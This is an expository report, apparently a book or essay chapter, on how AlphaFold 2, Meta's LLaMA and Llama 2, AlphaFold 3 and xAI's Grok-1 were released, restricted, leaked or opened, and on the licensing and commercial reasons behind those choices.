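The weights were available to download, though Fortune mistakenly reported on the first day that outside scientists would have to train the network themselves to get useful predictions. In *AlphaFold 2 is here*, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group confirmed that the program ran on any protein and said there was "no small print this time".

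Under the terms of the July 2021 release, a drug company that wanted to use AlphaFold 2 for profit would have had to train its own version. DeepMind had published code for running the model but not for training it, so the company would also have had to write the training code from the description in the paper. A large firm could have obtained the necessary computing power, since DeepMind had trained the model on the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks.

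DeepMind dropped the non-commercial condition in January 2022. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the project's official list of versions, records the new licence with the comment "There are no changes to the actual model parameters". Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main* shows the old and new wording of the project's instructions side by side, and the only change is the removal of the words about non-commercial use.

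The real reversal in the AlphaFold 2 case was small. DeepMind had forbidden commercial use of the weights, and six months later it permitted commercial use of the same weights. Concern about misuse does not explain the original restriction very well, since anyone could already download the files.

In its release notes, DeepMind gave no reason for the change. It may have dropped the restriction because it no longer protected much. Companies already had free use of the predicted structures of human proteins, which matter most for drug discovery. They needed the weights mainly for proteins not in the database, such as mutated or newly designed ones.

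The database was the part of the release that most biologists used. The European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, hosts it, and anyone can look up a structure on the website without running any software. EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* describes the first version, which covered nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms important to research. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, compared with the 17% that decades of experiments had covered.

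A year later, the database held structures for nearly every catalogued protein. In March 2026, EMBL-EBI announced that it had added millions of protein complexes. These files are the model's outputs, so DeepMind could have published all of them without releasing the weights. The database alone would have met many biologists' needs, but nobody could have used it to study a new protein or improve the method.

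### What DeepMind gained and what it kept

The AlphaFold 2 paper had about 40,000 citations by late 2025, and nearly 3.5 million researchers in 190 countries had used the database, according to WIRED's *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving*. Hassabis and Jumper won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize (Scientific American, *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*) and, in 2023, the Lasker Award for basic medical research. In 2024 they shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

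It is hard to say how much of this DeepMind owed to openness. In December 2020, before DeepMind had released anything, AlQuraishi suggested that AlphaFold 2 might one day win the company its first Nobel Prize. The contest result was impressive by itself. But a model that few people could use would not have earned 40,000 citations, and prize committees had more evidence to consider once other laboratories had used the predictions. Rothman (2023) praised AlphaFold in *Starting at Go*, an essay on the Lasker Award, for having already sped up work across chemistry, biology and medicine.

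DeepMind earned little money directly from AlphaFold. This reportedly caused friction inside Google over Hassabis's decision to give the model away, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026).

Alphabet had meanwhile prepared another way to profit from the work. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)* shows that Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with Hassabis as its chief executive, appointed its first officers on 24 February 2021. DeepMind released the code nearly five months later, and Alphabet announced the company only on 4 November. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised DeepMind on setting up Isomorphic Labs, describes it as a commercial venture that will build on AlphaFold 2, partly through partnerships with drug companies.

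DeepMind was deciding how to share AlphaFold 2 while its parent company, Alphabet, was setting up Isomorphic, a business based on it. The non-commercial licence suited Isomorphic because its competitors could not use the weights for profit. It is unknown whether DeepMind chose the licence for that reason, but it lifted the non-commercial condition less than three months after Alphabet announced the company.

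DeepMind mainly kept the means of building the next model, including the training code and the people who had made AlphaFold 2 work. Isomorphic could draw on both. A competitor with the same weights could predict the same structures, but it would have to work out for itself everything that DeepMind had learned and not written down.

DeepMind also went on sharing improvements for a while after the founding of Isomorphic. It had extended AlphaFold to protein complexes in late 2021, and during 2022 it published two more sets of weights that were more accurate on them. Complexes matter to drug companies, and CASP's organisers had named them as the next frontier. DeepMind became more restrictive with AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

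## Meta's LLaMA, from research-only access to a commercial licence, 2023

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Approved researchers could download the weights but not use them commercially. Within about a week, the weights were circulating on public file-sharing networks. In July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which almost any company could use for free. The order of events suggests the leak caused the change, but Meta also had commercial reasons for it.

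### A download for approved researchers

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, explain that they wanted models that would need little computing power to run after training. They therefore trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of its weights, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind on many tests, but it scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, against 69.3% for Google's PaLM.

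Meta made only LLaMA's code and paper open to everyone in 2023, though it described this as "publicly releasing" the model. Others had to apply for the weights, which came under a non-commercial licence. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would decide case by case whether to give them to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories.

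Meta said it set these limits "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but did not say which misuse it feared. It mentioned bias, toxic text and misinformation, but as problems that researchers could study better if they had the model. The approval process might have kept some malicious users out. The ban on commercial use was a weak protection against misuse, but it stopped competitors from building products on Meta's work, though Meta did not give that as a reason. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that LLaMA was not in any of Meta's own products at the time.

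### The leak and the takedown notices

The weights leaked on 3 March, according to the timeline in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Someone posted a torrent, a file that lets people copy data from one another's computers, on the anonymous message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

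The leak probably came from someone Meta had approved. A developer who goes by shawwn found a working download link among the torrent's files and concluded that Meta had sent it to the person who leaked the model. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy of the weights on another server.

Outsiders had the original LLaMA in a week, whereas they had needed about six months to produce good substitutes for GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2. They could hardly have afforded to reproduce LLaMA. Meta trained the largest version in about 21 days on 2,048 processors, which would cost roughly $2 million at the rental price shawwn quoted, about $2 per processor-hour.

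Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

At the same time, Meta tried to remove the copies. On 20 March an agent for the company sent GitHub a copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), about shawwn's download project. GitHub took action against the project's repository and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. This made the weights harder to find, but shawwn's script downloaded them from a server outside GitHub.

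The leak ended Meta's control over who had LLaMA but did not change the licence. A hobbyist could run the model at home with little fear of consequences, but a company that put it in a product would have been using it without permission. Meta had just shown it was willing to send legal notices.

### Alpaca and other models built on LLaMA

LLaMA was awkward to use at first because it only continued a text. To learn about relativity, a user had to type the beginning of an explanation and let the model finish it. Researchers at Stanford University changed this with Alpaca, which they announced on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe a short procedure:

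1. They took 175 examples of instructions with good answers, all written by people.
2. They showed these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 more. This cost less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the new examples. This took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

The second and third steps are a form of distillation. Five of the Stanford students then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

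That result overstates Alpaca by making it look like a $600 equivalent of a leading commercial model. Alpaca's developers judged the outputs themselves and tested only single exchanges. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca often made up facts. The $600 also left out the far larger cost of training LLaMA, so imitating a commercial model this cheaply depended on a good base model that someone else had paid to train. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, so "the base language model is still a key bottleneck".

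VentureBeat reports that Meta had given Stanford the weights under the research licence, so Stanford did not need the leak. The Stanford team published its data and method, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. It prohibited commercial use, partly because of Meta's licence and partly because OpenAI bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. The team took its public demo offline on 21 March, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

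The leak allowed people without Meta's approval to use the same method. Within weeks a Stanford graduate, Eric J. Wang, had published a version called Alpaca-LoRA that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Willison noted that LLaMA's smallest version ran "glacially slowly" on one. The Decoder lists Vicuna and OpenAssistant among the other chatbots based on LLaMA. It is usually unclear whether a developer had approved or leaked weights, so the leak cannot be credited with everything people built on the model.

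### What two senators asked Meta

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", and they put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions, which included:

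- what risk assessment it had made before the release, and how many researchers it had approved
- what it had done since to track LLaMA's spread and limit the damage
- whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own computers
- whether it had a rule for deciding when a model should not be public
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data

The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating AI. They objected mostly to Meta's lack of preparation. Meta had published measurements of bias but little about preventing abuse, and much less than OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

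They had less evidence of harm. Their one example of questionable use of LLaMA itself was automated conversation on the dating app Tinder. They also pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son asking for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product with safety training and LLaMA was a base model for researchers. But the base model had leaked, and anyone could now use it without safeguards.

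### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. It was a sibling release, because Meta trained new models and the new licence covered only those. Unlike most sibling releases, Llama 2 was better than the restricted model, the original LLaMA.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, in billions of weights | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Training text | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
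| Text it can handle at once | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Version trained for conversation | No | Yes |
| MMLU score, largest version | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| Who could get the weights | Approved applicants | Anyone who gave contact details and accepted the licence |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, with conditions |

The chat version was the larger change for most users. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used more than a million new examples from human annotators, many of them choices between two answers, to steer the model towards responses people preferred. The model Meta released did not lead the industry. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but on a standard programming test it scored 29.9%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

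One of two conditions aimed at competitors in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required a company to get Meta's separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release. Meta could refuse for any reason. The test applied only to that month, so a start-up that passed the threshold later would keep its rights. In effect, the clause excluded a handful of firms that were already very large. Fortune (2023) found the clause odd given the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement.

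The other condition prohibited using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2. Stanford had used OpenAI's outputs in this way to make Alpaca. Meta repeated the ban for Llama 3 in 2024, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* keeps the user threshold, but the ban is no longer among the conditions where it used to appear.

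These conditions, and a policy forbidding uses such as weapons development, spam and disinformation, put Llama 2 outside the usual definition of open source, although Meta called it open source.

### The safety testing

Meta documented Llama 2's safety much more fully than LLaMA's. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to make the chat models produce harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. Meta trained the models on the successful attempts and had the testers try again. At first, a tester working on the 7-billion-parameter model found 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a harmful answer. After several rounds, the rate fell to 0.45. Testers also checked whether the models would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues describe those findings as marginal and say Meta dealt with them, but give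 no details.

In a separate evaluation, human raters judged several chatbots' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke Meta's safety rules about as often as its competitors did, or less often. Meta's researchers warned that using the company's own rules probably favoured their model. They tested only answers in English.

Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but held it back because it had not had enough time to red-team the model. This safety reason was more specific than anything Meta had said about LLaMA in February, but the precaution was modest, since Meta had already released the larger 70-billion-parameter version.

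Red teaming mainly made Llama 2 safer for honest companies to use in their products. Meta also published the base models, which lacked the chat versions' safety training, and users could cheaply remove that training from the chat versions.

### Whether the leak caused the change

Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before it had announced the first LLaMA, so the leak did not prompt the project. Meta had also kept a more open release possible before the leak by training LLaMA only on publicly available data, which Touvron and colleagues said made the work "compatible with open-sourcing". But neither fact shows that Meta had already decided to allow commercial use.

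The first reports of a commercial licence appeared in mid-June, more than three months after the leak and about a week after the senators' letter. Meta said the red teaming had gone on for several months, so it too must have begun before the letter. The March takedown notices are weak evidence that Meta was still committed to restricting its models, because a company planning generous terms for its next model could also want to enforce the terms of the current one.

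Meta did not mention the leak when it announced Llama 2. Meta (2023) said that open models would let businesses build things they could not afford to develop alone, and that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It also argued that openness was safer, because many outsiders could test the models and help fix them. Meta had restricted access in February to prevent misuse, and it did not explain why it had changed its mind. The leak would have given it some experience relevant to that decision. But Meta was under questioning from the Senate and had good reason not to bring up the leak, so its silence does not show that the leak was unimportant.

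Meta's commercial reasons are easier to document. According to Slashdot's *Meta Wants Companies To Make Money Off Its Open-Source AI* (2023), Zuckerberg said in June that LLaMA or its successor would be "the engine" for AI agents that small businesses and creators could use on Meta's apps. The senators noted that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had called open models key to the company's commercial success. SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023), citing the Financial Times, presented the release as a way to compete with OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, Meta made its money from advertising, so it could gain from a free model that improved its other products. Meta later departed from this approach by keeping its Muse Spark model closed, then published an open version in 2026.

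The leak may still have made the decision easier. It showed that an approval process could fail within days, and it let Meta watch outsiders improve its model for free. Whether this persuaded anyone at Meta can only be inferred without a record of when the company chose the commercial licence. The leak better explains why Meta dropped the approval process than why it allowed commercial use. Hobbyists already had LLaMA, so businesses gained most from the new licence, because the leak had given them no right to use the model.

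## AlphaFold 3 and the protest over its missing code, 2024

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind had built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code on the day that model's paper appeared, but it withheld both the code and the weights of AlphaFold 3 and offered scientists a website limited to ten predictions a day. OpenAI and Meta had cited misuse when they restricted GPT-2 and LLaMA, whereas DeepMind said it was protecting a business. Within about a week, hundreds of people had signed a protest and DeepMind had promised to release the model to academics, which it did in November.

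### From single proteins to drugs and DNA

AlphaFold 2 and its extensions predict the shapes of proteins, alone or in groups. Much of what a protein does depends on other molecules that attach to it, including DNA, RNA and small molecules called ligands. Many drugs are ligands, so drug designers want to see how a ligand would sit in the target protein, but AlphaFold 2 could show only the protein.

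AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts how they fit together. The user enters a protein as a sequence and a ligand as a line of text that encodes its chemical structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes how the model places individual atoms by diffusion, the technique behind many AI image generators. During training, the developers displaced the atoms of known structures at random, and the model learned to restore them. To predict a new structure, it starts from random positions and removes the randomness in steps. Because it works directly with atoms instead of relying on the geometry of amino acids, as AlphaFold 2 did, it can handle almost any kind of molecule.

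Different random starting points, called seeds, lead to different answers. DeepMind usually ran five seeds, took five samples from each, and kept the sample with the highest confidence score.

The test most relevant to drugs was PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures of a protein with a ligand. The testers line up the predicted binding pocket with the real one and measure how far each of the ligand's N atoms is from its true position. They then combine these distances, d, into a root-mean-square deviation:

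RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

A prediction passes if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms. Squaring the distances gives large errors more weight. If half of a ligand's atoms are 1 ångström out of place and the other half are 3, the average error is 2 but the RMSD is about 2.24, so the prediction fails.

AlphaFold 3 clearly beat Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs into proteins, on the PoseBusters benchmark. Programs like Vina had an advantage in the test because they started from the protein's measured structure, which a drug designer working on a new target may not have. Isomorphic Labs' launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*, reports that the model was 50% more accurate on the benchmark than the best traditional methods.

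The model also made mistakes that matter to chemists. In 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions it got the handedness of a molecule wrong, like drawing a left glove instead of a right one. It could predict structure in parts of a protein that have none, and it predicted a fixed shape when real proteins move. AlphaFold 3 could speed up one step in drug discovery, but most of the work would remain. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe warned that even a perfect structure does not show whether a drug is toxic or will survive in the bloodstream, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN.

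### A website and pseudocode in place of the model

With the paper, DeepMind published a long description of AlphaFold 3, including its training settings and pseudocode, which sets out an algorithm step by step for human readers but does not run on a computer. The training data came from public sources. Outsiders therefore had the method and could get the data, but they had no working program.

Outside researchers could use the model only through the AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. It suited biologists with a few proteins to look up and no programming skills. But users could choose ligands only from a fixed list of common biological molecules, so they could not try the model on new drugs, the use that had attracted the most interest.

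The daily limit also ruled out large studies. DeepMind's main test set contained 8,856 structures, which would have taken one person almost two and a half years to run at ten a day. DeepMind had obtained its best antibody scores by running 1,000 seeds for each structure. Even if every job on the server had covered the usual five seeds, repeating this for a single antibody would have taken 20 days.

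DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day. The limit had reached 30 by the time of a later study of light-sensitive proteins, *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

### Isomorphic's contracts with drug companies

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, explained the restrictions to a *Nature* reporter by saying that DeepMind had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*).

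Isomorphic by then had customers. In January 2024 it had announced its first two contracts with drug companies, both for small molecules:

| | Eli Lilly | Novartis |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $45 million | $37.5 million |
| Further payments if the work succeeds | Up to $1.7 billion | Up to $1.2 billion |
| What Isomorphic works on | Several targets | Three undisclosed targets |

The Lilly figures come from a press release by Isomorphic Labs (2024). Goodwin, the law firm that advised on the Novartis contract, gives the contract's terms in *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024). Novartis also agreed to pay some research costs and a share of sales, from a mid-single-digit percentage to a little over 10%.

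Isomorphic Labs advertised the two contracts as worth nearly $3 billion, but only $82.5 million, about 3%, was certain. The rest depended on results that might take many years. Still, $82.5 million was significant income for a company of about 90 people. Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis* notes that Demis Hassabis was chief executive of both Isomorphic and DeepMind, so he was responsible for both the drug company's revenue and the research laboratory's reputation.

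The website's limits closely matched this business, since Isomorphic was selling its skill in designing small molecules and the public could not enter new ones. If DeepMind had released the weights without conditions, Lilly and Novartis could have run AlphaFold 3 themselves, though Isomorphic would still have had its staff and the other AI models it uses.

Safety explains the restrictions less well. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 specialists about the risks, and according to GEN, the lead developer John Jumper told reporters that the benefits to science far outweighed any added danger from biological weapons. Johnson, a doctoral student in computational protein engineering, found no statement in which DeepMind gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. In 2023, by contrast, DeepMind published the source code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers study genetic diseases,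 but withheld parts of the model and said this was to prevent unsafe uses.

### The reviewer's account and the open letter

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the paper's reviewers for *Nature*, requested the code several times during the review and never received it. GEN reports that Dunbrack told the editors it would be a mistake to publish without the code, and pointed out how much other researchers had built on AlphaFold 2. *Nature* then published a revised version that Dunbrack had not seen, although Dunbrack had tried several times to reach the editors.

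Other scientists learned about the missing code when the paper came out. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled researchers emailing one another within the hour. On 11 May, Wankowicz, Dunbrack and eight others posted a letter to *Nature*'s editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), and invited people to sign it. They submitted it to the journal three days later.

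Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues made three complaints:

- A reviewer had been unable to examine the code, which undermined the peer review.
- The website was too limited for anyone to test the paper's main claims, above all those about drugs.
- It would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and nobody could be sure that the result matched the original.

They accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but objected to a company claiming the prestige of a scientific paper without meeting the usual conditions. They wrote that the amount of detail DeepMind had disclosed was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website".

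More than 650 people had signed by 16 May and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Anyone could sign, a few people appear twice on the list, and one gave "Concerned Citizen" as an affiliation. But the list also includes Carolyn Bertozzi of Stanford, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and many leading structural biologists. DeepMind could not easily dismiss them as outsiders, because they used AlphaFold most and cited it in their papers.

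### How *Nature* defended the exception

*Nature*'s policy, as Johnson quotes it, requires authors to make their data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, described a more flexible rule in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), an article by Retraction Watch, a website that reports on problems in scientific publishing. She said that *Nature* accepts some papers without open code after weighing matters such as biosecurity and ethics, and that in such cases it works with the authors on a substitute, such as pseudocode.

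Skipper was describing the journal's general practice and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. But many readers took the remark as an explanation for AlphaFold 3. That explanation was awkward because DeepMind itself had given a commercial reason and its lead developer had played down the danger.

On 22 May 2024, *Nature* published an editorial, *AlphaFold3*, subtitled "why did Nature publish it without its code?" The editors argued that private money pays for most of the world's research and that much of that research never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. They wanted companies to submit papers, since even a paper without code spreads knowledge and lets reviewers question the claims. They also noted that *Nature*'s policy leaves the final decision about code to them.

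The critics replied that academics get no such exception. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the computational biologist who had tried to reconstruct AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind's hints in 2020, called this a double standard and feared it would lower expectations across the field. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, wrote that *Nature* had published "an advertisement and at best a white paper". Johnson suggested that DeepMind could have posted the work as a preprint until it was ready to share everything.

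*Nature*'s defence depends on what DeepMind would have done if the editors had insisted on the code. If DeepMind would have kept the work secret, publishing without the code gave scientists a detailed description they would not otherwise have had. But James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that many companies want *Nature*'s stamp of approval, which suggests the editors had some bargaining power. DeepMind released the code within six months, so *Nature* could perhaps have had both the paper and the code by waiting, or by requiring DeepMind to promise a release date before publication.

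### What outsiders could check without the code

DeepMind's critics and defenders tended to mean different things by reproducibility. The least demanding standard is that others can check the published scores. DeepMind had included AlphaFold 3's predictions for PoseBusters with the paper, so anyone could compare them with the real structures. Johnson's complaint that readers could only take the results on trust was therefore slightly too strong.

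Scientists also want to know whether a model works on structures its developers did not choose. AlphaFold 2 had passed such a test at CASP before its paper came out, but AlphaFold 3 had not gone through one. Researchers could test it on new proteins through the website, a few at a time, but not on new drugs.

One reader defended DeepMind in a comment on Retraction Watch's article, calculating that a dozen students, each using the site 20 times a day, could produce 7,000 structures a month. That is enough for a serious study of proteins, but extra accounts would not have let users model ligands outside the site's fixed list.

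Rebuilding a model is the most demanding way to reproduce it. *Nature* counted on the pseudocode to make this possible, and Wankowicz and colleagues predicted that it would waste months of effort. Both were right, as several teams rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from the description in three to six months.

The protesters' point about validation is harder to answer. Connor Leahy had needed OpenAI's help to measure how far his copy of GPT-2 fell short of the original. A team that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 and got worse results would not have known whether it had made a mistake or the paper had left something out.

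Some research requires the weights. AlQuraishi pointed out that many scientists had studied AlphaFold 2 to learn why it succeeded or failed, and that nobody could do this with AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced them. Others had adapted AlphaFold 2 to particular kinds of protein. A website that returns only finished structures is of little use for either purpose, even with a high daily limit.

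### The promise in May and the release in November

DeepMind gave way before *Nature* published its editorial. Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's chief AI officer, wrote on X that they were working on releasing the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. According to a note in the 16 May version of the open letter, this announcement came after the letter had gathered more than 500 signatures.

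Johnson welcomed the promise but noted that a post on X was not binding. The post gave few details and set a distant deadline. *Nature* said only that it would update the paper once the code was released.

In October, two days after the announcement of Hassabis and Jumper's Nobel Prize, Science Media Centre Spain (2024) published a commentary that complained again about AlphaFold 3's closed publication.

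On 11 November, just days before its promised deadline, DeepMind released the code and began to take requests for the weights. VentureBeat called the release unexpected, though only the exact date can have been a surprise. On 27 November *Nature* published a short *Addendum* to the paper with a link to the code.

### Separate terms for the code, the weights and the predictions

Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, announced the release on a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco, and linked to a *Nature* article whose headline called the model "now open source". Goddard warned that the model was for non-commercial use only and that users needed Google's approval to get the weights. AlphaFold 3 was therefore not open source by the usual definition.

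| | Code | Weights | Predicted structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get them | Anyone | People at non-commercial organisations whom Google approves | Anyone to whom a user gives them |
| Commercial use | Forbidden at first, later allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Passing them on | Allowed | Only within the user's organisation | Allowed, if the terms go with them |

To request the weights for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, applicants fill in a form with their name, country, work email address and organisation, along with a public website that confirms the organisation exists. Universities, charities, research institutes, news organisations and government bodies are eligible. Google aims to reply within two or three working days and can refuse anyone at its "sole discretion". Academics may not use the weights for research they do on behalf of a company.

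Each copy of the weights contains an identifier that links it to the access request, and Google records who downloaded it. The identifier could show whose copy was leaked, which gives recipients a reason to be careful, but it cannot prevent a leak like LLaMA's.

Universities have had to arrange their computing around these rules. Boston University tells each person who uses AlphaFold 3 on its shared computers to request a personal copy of the weights. *AlphaFold 3*, a guide from Monash University in Australia, recommends legal advice for any project that has or may have commercial interests. That could cover much of academic biology, since university scientists often patent discoveries or work with drug companies.

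Google also forbids people to use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model. DeepMind had itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model. Early versions of AlphaFold 3 tended to give loose, unstructured parts of proteins false compact shapes, so Abramson and colleagues added AlphaFold 2 predictions, which show these regions as long, open loops, to the training data. Competitors can still train on predictions from AlphaFold 2, the weaker model, because its weights are free for any use.

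DeepMind first published the code under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. It later moved the code to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the current instructions in its public *AlphaFold 3* repository. The weights stayed under their original terms, whereas DeepMind had eventually opened AlphaFold 2's weights to companies.

The new licence for the code does not help drug companies much, because they would still have to train their own weights without DeepMind's training code.

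### The versions that others built

AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode soon after the paper appeared. By June, several teams were trying to make fully accessible versions (Callaway, 2024, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, *Nature*). Companies produced results the fastest.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, published HelixFold3 in August and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on proteins, nucleic acids and common ligands. In September Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up, released Chai-1 and reported a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3, a difference too small to mean much on 428 structures. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had released its version, Protenix, with its training code by early November.

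All three companies let people download the weights without applying for approval, but at first they too forbade commercial use. Chai Discovery made an exception for its website, which drug companies could use for their own projects.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1 about a week after DeepMind's release. They also reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, and they released the weights and training code under the permissive MIT licence. A drug company could therefore download a comparable model and adapt it to its own data without paying a licence fee.

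These accuracy figures come from the developers, who chose the tests and had an incentive to make their models look good. Even so, outsiders had matched a leading model in about half a year, as they had with GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2.

### Why DeepMind changed course

The protest most likely prompted DeepMind's promise. The company had just told *Nature* that a website struck the right balance, but it "swiftly reversed course" after the criticism, according to a *Nature* news report reprinted by Human Progress. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also links the release of the code to the petition.

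It seems likely that DeepMind had not decided on a release by 8 May, or had left the matter open in case nobody objected. It may have been planning one all along, since it had shared AlphaFold 2, and Kohli and Jaderberg wrote in May as if the work was already under way. But if it had a firm plan, it is hard to see why it didn't say so in the paper, where one sentence would have answered much of the criticism and spared *Nature* some embarrassment.

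The reproductions may have made the promise easier to give and to keep, but they cannot explain it, because none of them existed in May. DeepMind had seen how quickly Baker's group caught up with AlphaFold 2, and it had just published a far more detailed description of its method, so it could expect academics to have a substitute before long. By November three reproductions were available, and breaking the promise would have angered scientists while protecting very little.

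DeepMind did not say how it chose the six-month deadline. Preparing research code for thousands of outside users takes time, and the delay also gave Isomorphic half a year in which no other laboratory could run the full model. Either would be a sufficient reason for the delay.

The terms of the release are better evidence of what DeepMind cared about. DeepMind gave academics nearly everything they had asked for, but gave Isomorphic's competitors and customers no right to use the weights. It therefore kept the balance that Kohli had described in May, but drew the line between academic and commercial users instead of between its own staff and everyone else. Scientists at Moderna, GSK and Genentech who had signed the open letter still could not use AlphaFold 3 at work.

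## Older models opened by xAI and a change of course at Baidu, 2024–2025

Google DeepMind had given access to AlphaFold 3 to academics but not to drug companies. Elon Musk's company xAI instead divided its models by age, selling access to the newest and publishing the weights of two older ones. The Chinese search company Baidu argued through 2024 that closed models would win, then published the weights of a family of current models in June 2025. xAI and Baidu said almost nothing about misuse when explaining their decisions, although OpenAI and Meta had cited it in earlier cases.

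### Grok-1 and the lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023, at first only for paying subscribers of Musk's social network X. On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded, accusing it of abandoning its open, charitable mission. OpenAI answered within a week by publishing old emails. In one of them, as Lopatto and Robertson (2026) recount, Musk had replied "yup" to a suggestion that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. On 11 March Musk announced that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and on 17 March it published Grok-1.

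xAI gave no reason in its short announcement, *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). The timing suggests that Musk wanted to stop critics from pointing out that he was suing a company for secrecy while selling a closed model himself. The release also cost xAI little, because it announced a better model, Grok-1.5, only 12 days later.

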